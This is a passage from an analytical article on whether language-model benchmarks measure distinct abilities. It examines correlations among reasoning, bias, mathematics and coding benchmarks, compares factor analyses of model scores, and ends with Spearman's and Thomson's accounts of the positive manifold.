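The same study also tested whether benchmarks correlate because of how they score answers. Desai and colleagues used two facts to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks: whether the two shared a category, and whether they shared a format. The three formats were multiple choice, free responses matched against an answer key, and free responses judged by another language model. Because pairs that have a benchmark in common are not independent, they assessed significance with a partial Mantel test, which shuffles the benchmarks many times. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a category, and both were significant. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for category fell to −0.058.

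The apparently strong effect of format, a coefficient of 0.275, is poor evidence that format matters more than ability among reasoning benchmarks. Format and category almost coincide in these benchmarks. A language model judges the answers in every refusal benchmark except one, and in none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of two benchmarks both being judged by a model from the effect of both testing refusal. The two formats that the reasoning benchmarks use, multiple choice and matching against a key, did not separate cleanly.

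The one exception is SGBench's multiple-choice test of refusal, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the judged refusal benchmarks. The bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison, because several of them give separate scores for gender and race. Correlations between two scores from the same benchmark, such as BBQ on gender and BBQ on race, were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. Gender bias and racial bias may actually occur together in models, but that wouldn't explain why different measures of gender bias agree so little.

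A benchmark may also belong in a different category from the one it was given. BBQ is a test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that, ignoring signs, BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.23. The same comparison supports OR-Bench's existing label of over-refusal, because OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any capability category.

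BBQ probably measures something other than bias to a large extent, but "reasoning" may be too specific a name for it. The bias benchmarks often correlate weakly with one another, so BBQ could easily correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with them, and the reasoning benchmarks are indistinguishable from the knowledge benchmarks in the same table. The result would look much the same if BBQ tracked general ability. That would still matter to readers of model releases, because BBQ was the only bias benchmark from the study's list that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

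### Mathematics, and agreement as a mark of quality

Qian and colleagues give mathematics a category of its own. For each of their 15 benchmarks, they report the average Kendall correlation with the other four in its category:

| Category | Average correlation with the other four |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 0.52, AMC 0.70, MATH-500 0.70, OlympiadBench 0.75, OmniMath 0.76 |
| General reasoning | DROP 0.71, SIQA 0.73, BBH 0.75, CommonsenseQA 0.75, ARC 0.79 |
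| Knowledge and understanding | MMLU-Pro 0.65, IFBench 0.71, IFEval 0.75, EQ-Bench 0.75, SuperGPQA 0.79 |

The benchmarks in the third category test different things. IFBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions, EQ-Bench tests emotional intelligence, and the other two consist mostly of difficult academic questions. Their average correlation is 0.73, compared with 0.69 for mathematics and 0.75 for general reasoning, and these differences are too small to be meaningful with 11 models. Because such a mixed set of benchmarks correlates about as strongly as the other categories do, correlation within a category can't establish that its benchmarks measure one ability.

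Qian and colleagues don't report correlations between categories, but they list each model's average score in each one, which is enough to calculate them:

| Category averages | Kendall correlation over 11 models |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and general reasoning | 0.49 |
| Mathematics and knowledge | 0.45 |
| General reasoning and knowledge | 0.82 |

Averaging five benchmarks reduces noise, so these correlations should be higher than those between single benchmarks. The correlation between general reasoning and knowledge is higher, which fits what Desai and colleagues found. The two correlations involving mathematics are well below 0.69, the typical correlation between two single mathematics benchmarks. In this group of models, mathematics therefore passes the test for discriminant validity, but general reasoning doesn't.

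Certain models account for much of this separation. The larger Llama 3.1 model comes second in general reasoning but seventh in mathematics. The middle-sized of the three Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output comes fifth in mathematics but ninth in general reasoning. Different training would be a natural explanation, since R1 was built to work through problems at length. If so, models with more uniform training might show no separation. The 11 models, most of them related to Qwen, aren't enough to establish how general the pattern is.

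Qian and colleagues calculate agreement for a different purpose, as one of three signs of a good benchmark, on the grounds that effective benchmarks of similar capabilities should rank models similarly. That is reasonable only if the other benchmarks are sound and measure the same thing. MMLU-Pro's low figure of 0.65, for example, may be due to the choice of benchmarks it was compared with, since three of the four test instruction following or emotional intelligence. Benchmarks that share a flaw could also agree perfectly with each other. A new benchmark would show low agreement if it tested a neglected part of mathematics, or if its questions were fresh and models had already seen the questions in all the others.

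The paper acknowledges a circularity problem in using benchmarks to evaluate benchmarks. It responds by choosing widely used benchmarks for comparison and adding two measures that don't depend on other benchmarks: how far apart the models' scores are, and how often a smaller model correctly answers a question that a larger model in the same family gets wrong. Wide use is not evidence of validity, but the extra measures help, and they can contradict the measure of agreement between benchmarks. Of the 15 benchmarks, AIME 2024 agrees least with its category, but it gets the highest overall quality score because it does well on the two added measures.

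Agreement was also a poor criterion for shortening the benchmarks. When Qian and colleagues kept only the benchmarks that agreed best with the rest of their category, the resulting model ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.62 with the ranking from the full set. Selecting individual questions by each of the other two measures gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. The comparison is a little unfair because dropping whole benchmarks loses more content than dropping questions from each.

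### Coding

The newest models share too few results to fill a table of coding benchmarks. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) calculate no correlations in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, but they collected the nine coding benchmarks in the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only two, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appear in all three reports. It is also often unclear what the benchmarks are supposed to have in common. Of the eight with enough documentation, Berndt and colleagues found an explicit statement of the ability being measured for only two, and had to infer it from the tasks for the other six.

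Other researchers have compared a few coding benchmarks at a time. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, list the scores of ten models on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench items that people have checked, SWE-bench Multilingual extends the format to nine programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EDIT-Bench*, compared their own benchmark of code editing with SWE-bench and with Aider Polyglot, which uses programming exercises. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test whether a model can make software run faster. The figures for EDIT-Bench are Pearson correlations and the others are Spearman:

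| Benchmarks | Models or submissions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual | 10 | 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| GSO and SWE-fficiency | 8 | 0.45 | −0.37 to 0.88 |
| EDIT-Bench and SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69 |
| EDIT-Bench and Aider Polyglot | 17 | 0.24 | −0.27 to 0.65 |

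The two versions of SWE-bench share a format and a way of collecting items, so we would expect them to agree closely. Comparing SWE-bench Verified with Terminal-Bench is a better test of whether coding is one ability, and these two also agree fairly well. Yu and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to two models. Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B ranks ninth and sixth.

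Much of the agreement comes from including models of very different ability, whose scores on SWE-bench Verified run from 39% to 81%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines 29 pairs of neighbouring entries at the top of that benchmark's leaderboard and finds no statistically significant difference within any pair. A correlation calculated over those entries alone would therefore mean little.

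EDIT-Bench has the lowest correlations in the table. Chi and colleagues built it from requests that nearly 500 programmers typed into an editing tool during their own work. The requests are often terse. One programmer just pasted in an error message, and another wrote "do not use R style, use python style". The model has to infer what the programmer wants from the code and the part they highlighted. Aider Polyglot's instructions are about two and a half times as long on average, and its problems come from teaching exercises. Chi and colleagues suggest that such differences explain the weak correlations, which would mean that writing code to a clear specification and inferring what a programmer wants are partly separate skills.

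Noise could explain them too. EDIT-Bench's 540 problems are translations of just 109 originals into several human languages, so a model's score shifts by about 5 points depending on which originals happen to be included. Chi and colleagues tested the best model from each of the seven leading families. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65%, and the other six scored between 53% and 56.5%, so the order of those six is largely due to chance. Some failures also had little to do with understanding intentions. GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 mini, partly because it indented code incorrectly.

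Chi and colleagues report p-values that make their correlations look better established than they are. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the true correlation were zero. They give 0.06 for Aider Polyglot, 0.2 for SWE-bench, and 0.01 for the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where the correlation is 0.11 over 30 models. The usual test converts a correlation r over n models to t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²). For Aider Polyglot, t is 0.24 × 3.87/0.97, or 0.96, which gives a p-value of about 0.35. The same test gives a p-value of 0.21 for SWE-bench, which matches the reported one, but 0.56 for Chatbot Arena. A p-value of 0.06 over 17 models, or of 0.01 over 30, would need a correlation of about 0.46, so either the p-values or some of the correlations must be wrong. If the correlations are right, none of the three differs significantly from zero, and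 the intervals are wide enough to allow a moderately strong relationship.

GSO and SWE-fficiency cover almost the same subject, but they rank 9 of 28 pairs of submissions in opposite orders. One of the eight submissions differs by five places between the two rankings. Part of the reason is that the benchmarks use different scoring rules. GSO counts the share of tasks on which a model's code reaches the standard of a reference solution. SWE-fficiency takes a harmonic mean, an average that a few very poor results can pull down sharply. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results in the style of GSO raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.76, but applying SWE-fficiency's rule to GSO lowered it to 0.24. So a shared scoring rule doesn't reliably produce agreement, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks. With only eight submissions, a few changes in rank are enough to cause swings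 of this size.

LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, is harder to classify. Yu and colleagues took ten base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools, and compared their LiveCodeBench scores with the finished versions' scores on the two agent benchmarks. The Spearman correlation was 0.46 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 with Terminal-Bench. For HumanEval, the two correlations were −0.39 and −0.57. These figures partly reflect how each developer trained its model afterwards, so they don't compare the benchmarks directly. But later training can't fully explain them, because the base models' scores on RepoBench, which tests completing code with the help of other files in the same project, had a correlation of 0.83 with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

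Yu and colleagues suspect that the older benchmarks correlate weakly because base models' scores bunch near the top. On MBPP, a set of short problems with a correlation of only 0.09, scores run from 67% to 86%. But RepoBench correlates more strongly even though its scores cover a narrower range, from 73% to 83%. It more likely does well because, like SWE-bench, it requires a model to use code from several parts of a project.

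Scores on different types of coding task can correlate weakly even within one benchmark. *DevBench* (2026) reports the Spearman correlations between its six types of task. Understanding what code is for correlates 0.74 with continuing a pattern in code, but only 0.16 with using a programming interface correctly. The average over all 15 pairs of task types is 0.44. Each correlation is calculated across 54 combinations of nine models and six programming languages, so it also depends on which languages make each type of task harder. Two types of task could therefore correlate weakly even if they ranked the nine models identically in every language.

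## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Researchers have to group benchmarks into categories before they can compare correlations within and between those categories, but factor analysis doesn't require this grouping. It uses a table of correlations to identify a small number of unobserved variables, called latent factors, that could have produced them. If mathematics is a separate ability, the mathematics benchmarks should share a factor that other benchmarks don't depend on. Published analyses have kept between one and eight factors, and much of that variation comes from how researchers decided the number to keep.

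### How factor analysis works

The simplest version has one factor. A model's score on each benchmark, in standard deviations from the average, is then

score = loading × factor + remainder

Each model has a single value of the factor, which affects its score on every benchmark. A benchmark's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The remainder of the score comes from noise and anything that only that benchmark measures, so the remainders on different benchmarks are unrelated. The correlation between two benchmarks is therefore the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.63. Factor analysis uses the correlations to estimate the loadings.

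Take two mathematics and two commonsense benchmarks, and two invented cases:

| | Even case | Split case |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between the two commonsense benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between any mathematics and any commonsense benchmark | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.92, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 2.92, 0.68, 0.20, 0.20 |

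Each eigenvalue is the variance across models of a weighted combination of the benchmark scores, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each of the four standardised benchmarks has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to 4. The first combination is the one with the largest variance. In both cases it gives each benchmark a weight of ½, and its variance is 2.92, or 73% of the total. The second combination must be uncorrelated with the first. In the split case it subtracts the commonsense scores from the mathematics scores, so it shows whether a model is better at one than the other, and its variance is 0.68.

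One factor accounts for the correlations in the even case. If every benchmark has a loading of 0.80, every pair should have a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and every pair does. In the split case, the best single factor also has loadings of 0.80, but the predicted correlation of 0.64 is 0.16 too low for pairs from the same subject and 0.08 too high for the other pairs. With 20 models, errors of that size could easily be due to chance, because a correlation of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.14. With 500 models, the standard error is about 0.03, and one factor clearly doesn't fit. The first component's share is 73% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

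Two factors fit the split case exactly. Each benchmark loads 0.89 on a factor for its own subject, and the two factors correlate at 0.70. The fit is equally good if every benchmark instead loads 0.75 on a general factor and 0.49 on a smaller factor for its subject. Researchers choose between such descriptions by rotation, which re-expresses a solution in a form that is easier to interpret without changing its fit. Whether an analysis reports a general factor or several correlated ones is therefore partly a choice of presentation.

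Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. In parallel analysis, they generate many sets of random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and calculate the eigenvalues of each set. They usually keep a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. This is usually stricter than Kaiser's rule because some benchmarks correlate by chance, which pushes the largest random eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few models.

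Both rules would keep only one factor in the split case, because the second eigenvalue, 0.68, is below 1. With five mathematics and five commonsense benchmarks and the same correlations, the second eigenvalue would be 1.40, so Kaiser's rule would keep two factors. Parallel analysis would also keep two with 500 models, where the threshold is roughly 1.2, but probably only one with 96 models, where it is roughly 1.5. The same two abilities can therefore count as one factor or two, depending on the number of benchmarks and models.

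Principal component analysis (PCA) uses weighted combinations of the scores and has no remainder term. In the even case, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance, but the single factor accounts for only 64% (0.80 squared). The component's share is larger because it includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Some researchers instead report a factor's share of the common variance, which excludes the remainders. These three percentages are not directly comparable.

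### Models up to early 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. They took 27 tasks from HELM, with an average correlation of 0.56, and kept three factors using the Hull method, which weighs fit against the number of factors. The factors account for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. These are some of the loadings:

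| Task | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| MATH | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.02 | −0.06 | 1.01 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| HellaSwag | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| OpenbookQA (commonsense science) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The Pile (predicting text) | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The mathematics benchmarks load on one factor and the two commonsense benchmarks on another, which fits their category labels. But tests of bias and toxicity also load strongly on the same factor as the mathematics benchmarks, so it isn't a specifically mathematical ability. Burnell and colleagues suggest that BBQ, one of the bias tests, requires models to reason instead of relying on stored associations. Training may also have helped create the factors. Models trained to follow instructions did better on the reasoning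 factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50).

The analysis had barely more models than tasks, and 17 of the 29 models came from OpenAI or Cohere. A common index of fit was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis put most tasks in the same groups, which is somewhat reassuring about the method, but it relied on the same narrow sample of models.

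Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed many more models. They took 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. They used a theory of human intelligence to predict four abilities (reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge) that would all depend on a general factor.

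That model failed because it fitted the data only with negative variances, which are impossible. One possible reason is that Ilić and Gignac put GSM8K with HellaSwag under reasoning. In the table of correlations, GSM8K correlates only 0.58 with HellaSwag but 0.80 with a composite of mathematics questions that they put under quantitative knowledge.

Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. The final model has a general factor, which accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading and knowledge. To reach an acceptable fit, it also allows three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what these factors explain: HellaSwag with WinoGrande, two history tests, and two mathematics tests. Each extra correlation is statistically equivalent to a small factor for that pair, so the model is more complex than its two named factors suggest.

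Their table gives a real example with two mathematics and two commonsense benchmarks. In WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, the model resolves an ambiguous sentence by choosing between two words.

| | GSM8K | Mathematics composite | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | | | |
| Mathematics composite | 0.80 | 1 | | |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1 | |
| WinoGrande | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1 |

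A single factor can't explain these correlations, even though the first component accounts for 80% of the variance and Kaiser's rule would keep only that one (the eigenvalues are 3.18, 0.58, 0.20 and 0.03). The four benchmarks can be split into two pairs in three ways. If there were one factor, multiplying the two pairs' correlations would give the same product each time, because each product would contain all four loadings. The products are instead 0.76 (0.80 × 0.95), 0.42 (0.58 × 0.73) and 0.42 (0.69 × 0.61). With 591 models, chance can't account for that gap. Format can't either, because GSM8K requires free responses and the other three are multiple choice.

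The two commonsense benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, may appear separate from the mathematics ones partly because they are easier. Their median scores were 82% and 79%, compared with 9% on GSM8K and 38% on the mathematics composite. The relationship between scores on an easy benchmark and a hard one tends to be curved, which lowers their Pearson correlation even if both benchmarks measure the same ability.

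The evidence for a mathematics factor is weaker still when all five mathematics tests are included. On average, they correlate 0.64 with one another and 0.72 with a composite of medical and health questions. Some of the mathematics tests are short, with as few as 29 questions, but the correlation with the health composite is still higher after correcting for reliability (0.79, compared with 0.75 among the mathematics tests). A model's health score predicts its score on one of these mathematics tests about as well as its score on another mathematics test does.

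Theories of human abilities transfer badly to language models, and so do some factor structures from human questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models' answers to a personality questionnaire did not form the five factors found in people. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models answered survey questions as simulated people. For 10 of them, the match to the human factor structure on a work engagement questionnaire was within the range that randomly shuffled questions would produce. Questionnaires about personality and attitudes are only indirect evidence about ability tests, but these results are another reason not to assume that benchmarks group models' abilities the way similar tests group people's.

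### Newer models

Analyses of newer models mostly find one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure the same construct. As the split case shows, a single retained factor with a 75% share could also occur if there are narrower abilities that too few benchmarks measure for parallel analysis to detect.

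Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for one such ability in the same company's scores from July 2026. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as writing professional documents or operating a computer by typed commands. The analysis used the 96 configurations with complete scores. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some of the 96 are near-duplicates. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79 from random data, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By the rule Zhu fixed in advance, the work benchmarks did not form a factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded mainly on the same one.

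Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Each model's average score on those 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was statistically significant with linear methods. It reversed with methods based on decision trees, but those predicted less accurately overall. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than an average did, so the extra information was not specific to paid work. The scores seem to contain more than one dimension, even though parallel analysis keeps only one.

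Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests what another dimension might be. It applies PCA to benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of video understanding and computer use. The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and the second is only borderline significant. The second component gives positive weights to benchmarks on which models carry out tasks as agents, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

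The second component may reflect one developer's priorities, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores, each from the five most similar models. This could make Claude models look more alike if their scores were often used to estimate each other's. The weak second component better supports the view that models' strengths vary by developer than the view that agency and mathematics are opposing abilities.

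Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor is weakening. The argument rests on a PCA of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval in four periods:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Models trained to reason at length before answering arrived in the last period. According to Krakauer, these models specialise, so one component no longer captures as much. But four models are too few to show this. Random scores for four models on four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average, so the observed 64% is barely informative. Models from the same period are also more alike than models from several years, which lowers the correlations. When Krakauer instead added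 models in order of release and kept the earlier ones, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period is too small to confirm a second factor.

### Removing the effect of model size

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is mostly a stand-in for model size. He analyses the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no model had beaten the average human when its builders selected them. The subtasks include tracking objects as they change hands and recognising sarcasm. Spearman correlations between subtasks range from 0.11 to 0.93 and average 0.64.

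Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts scores on each subtask from the logarithm of the number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so model size explains part of the agreement between subtasks, but much of it remains. With 19 subtasks, an average correlation of 0.48 means the first component explains at least 51% of the variance, compared with at least 66% before the correction.

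The main analysis compares four factor models, each with the five factors that parallel analysis had suggested. Two use raw scores and two use transformed scores:

transformed score = ln[(score − c)/(1 − score)]

where c is the score expected from guessing. With four answer options, scores of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% become −1.39, −0.13, 1.01 and 2.64, so the transformation magnifies differences near the top and near the guessing rate. Within each pair, one factor model ignores size and the other includes it as a cause of the abilities.

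| Scores | Size as a cause | Shares of common variance, two largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | Not reported |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36% |

Comparing the first row with the last, Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is an illusion. The third row contradicts this, because the dominant factor had already split in two when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding size then changed almost nothing. The new factors are also still related to size, which explains 38% and 55% of the variance in the two largest, compared with 47% for the dominant factor in the first model. Including size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but it slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

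Kearns also tested whether the new factors predict scores better than principal components. He hid one subtask at a time, fitted a prediction on the weakest 80% of models, and applied it to the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with the factors, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone. The factors did better than the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and 70% of it came from one subtask, about working out when something could have happened.

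Size is becoming harder to control for, because many developers no longer publish parameter counts. Zhu controlled for release date instead. In a three-factor solution, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points. Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Parallel analysis still kept one factor in both studies. Newer models have better data and training methods as well as larger sizes, so correcting for release date also removes some real improvement in ability.

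Scale also affects scores on some benchmarks more than others. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the skills represented by MATH, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks grow differently with scale. Models of different sizes can therefore have different relative strengths, and removing the effect of size hides those differences along with the general improvement.

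### Why the number of factors differs

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept the most factors. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including comprehension of long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and required the factors to explain 85% of the variance together. Kaiser's rule is lenient with this many tasks, since random scores for the same number of models and tasks would give a largest eigenvalue of about 3. Maimon and colleagues describe eight as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and don't present it as the only correct number.

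| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit, after parallel analysis suggested 1 | 2 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
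| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The choice of tasks limits what a factor analysis can find. With five benchmarks, an analysis can't reliably separate more than one or two abilities, and an ability that only one benchmark measures is counted as part of that benchmark's unique variance. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because four of their tasks measure how well a model predicts text. Krakauer's benchmarks all consist of text questions or short programs, while Epoch AI's also include video and computer use. This is probably one reason the first component accounts for 90% of the variance in Krakauer's analysis and only about half in Epoch AI's.

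The choice of models affects the results just as much. Because Kearns uses thousands of models, small factors pass a test that they would fail with 96. Kearns's models are also all openly downloadable, and many are adapted from others, whereas Zhu's include the leading commercial models. The abilities will merge into one factor if most developers improve them all together, but the same benchmarks may separate into several factors if some developers specialise.

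### Whether mathematics has its own factor

Factor loadings, unlike the number of factors, show which benchmarks belong together, and they give mixed support to mathematics as a category. Maimon and colleagues found that their mathematics benchmark loaded on the same factor as a summarisation benchmark. They attribute this to both tasks requiring exactness, but this explanation is speculative because they named the factors with the help of language models after seeing which tasks loaded on them.

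GSM8K and MATH loaded together in Burnell and colleagues' analysis but fell into different groups in Krakauer's. After Krakauer subtracted the first component from scores on five benchmarks, GSM8K correlated 0.53 with the coding benchmark HumanEval, and MATH correlated 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated −0.80. Krakauer concludes that there are separate groups for reasoning and for carrying out procedures.

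The negative correlations are weak evidence of a trade-off. When five benchmarks load about equally on a component, subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above its expected score on one benchmark must be below it on others. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. Correcting for release date doesn't impose this constraint, so it gives better evidence for the grouping. After that correction, GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90, MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. The pattern is still uncertain because there are only 19 models, and difficulty could again be the cause, since GSM8K is much easier than MATH.

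Mathematics stands out more clearly among the subjects of MMLU. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that most subjects lie close to a general trait, and that the clearest exceptions are high-school and college mathematics and physics. But even here mathematics isn't uniform, because abstract algebra and college mathematics lie in opposite directions on the next most important dimension.

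*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applies a three-factor model to 858 individual questions from six benchmarks. GSM8K questions dominate one factor, HellaSwag questions another, and questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the third. The paper names the GSM8K factor quantitative reasoning. However, GSM8K is the only one of the six benchmarks that is devoted to mathematics and the only one that normally requires a worked-out numerical answer, so the factor could represent either mathematical ability or something peculiar to GSM8K. Adding questions from a second mathematics benchmark in another format would help to separate these possibilities, because the new questions should load on the same factor only if it extends beyond GSM8K.

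## What besides a single ability can make scores correlate

Most factor analyses of benchmark scores find one large factor, but a factor only summarises correlations and doesn't show what causes them. People's scores on different mental tests also nearly all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, and psychologists have argued about its cause for over a century. A single general ability is only one of the explanations they have proposed. Correlations between AI models' scores have further possible causes, such as differences in the models' sizes and release dates.

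### Spearman's general ability

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, described the positive manifold in 1904. He attributed it to a general ability, g, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy that affects performance on every test. In his theory, each test also depends on a factor specific to that test, which doesn't contribute to the correlations between tests.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this view of g to a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings in different places correlate because temperature, a real quantity, causes them all. The alternative is to treat g like an economic index, which summarises many prices or companies but causes none of the changes in them.

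Spearman's evidence went beyond positive correlations. If one factor causes all the correlations among four tests, then r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃, because both products contain the same four loadings. Spearman collected many sets of human scores that seemed to satisfy this equation, but Ilić and Gignac's two mathematics and two commonsense benchmarks do not satisfy it.

Nobody has established what g is. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list processing speed, working memory and brain size among the candidates, but note that researchers haven't accepted any of them as the sole cause. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the general factor in language models may come from an underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems. They don't identify a mechanism, and leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or learned achievement.

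### Thomson's many small skills

Spearman's pattern can also arise without a general ability. Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, demonstrated this by using dice to imitate ten tests taken by 36 boys. Each die stood for a small independent factor, and a boy's score on a test was the sum of the dice that counted towards it. Of the 145 dice for each boy, 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five of the ten. Two tests correlated because they had dice in common:

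correlation = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

One pair of tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, so the expected correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all 5,220 dice and applied Spearman's criterion, which treated a value near 1 as evidence of a general factor. The average was 1.04. Thomson concluded only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish general ability from overlapping smaller factors, not that general ability was a fiction.

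Thomson had chosen those overlaps deliberately, but in later versions of the theory he left them to chance. Suppose AI models have 100 independent skills, so that a model's level on one doesn't help predict its level on another. Each benchmark draws on 60 of them at random, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 60. Each skill in the first benchmark has a 60% chance of being in the second, so two benchmarks share 36 skills on average. The expected correlation is 36/√(60 × 60), or 0.6. Nearly all pairs would share between 31 and 41 skills, which gives correlations from 0.52 to 0.68.

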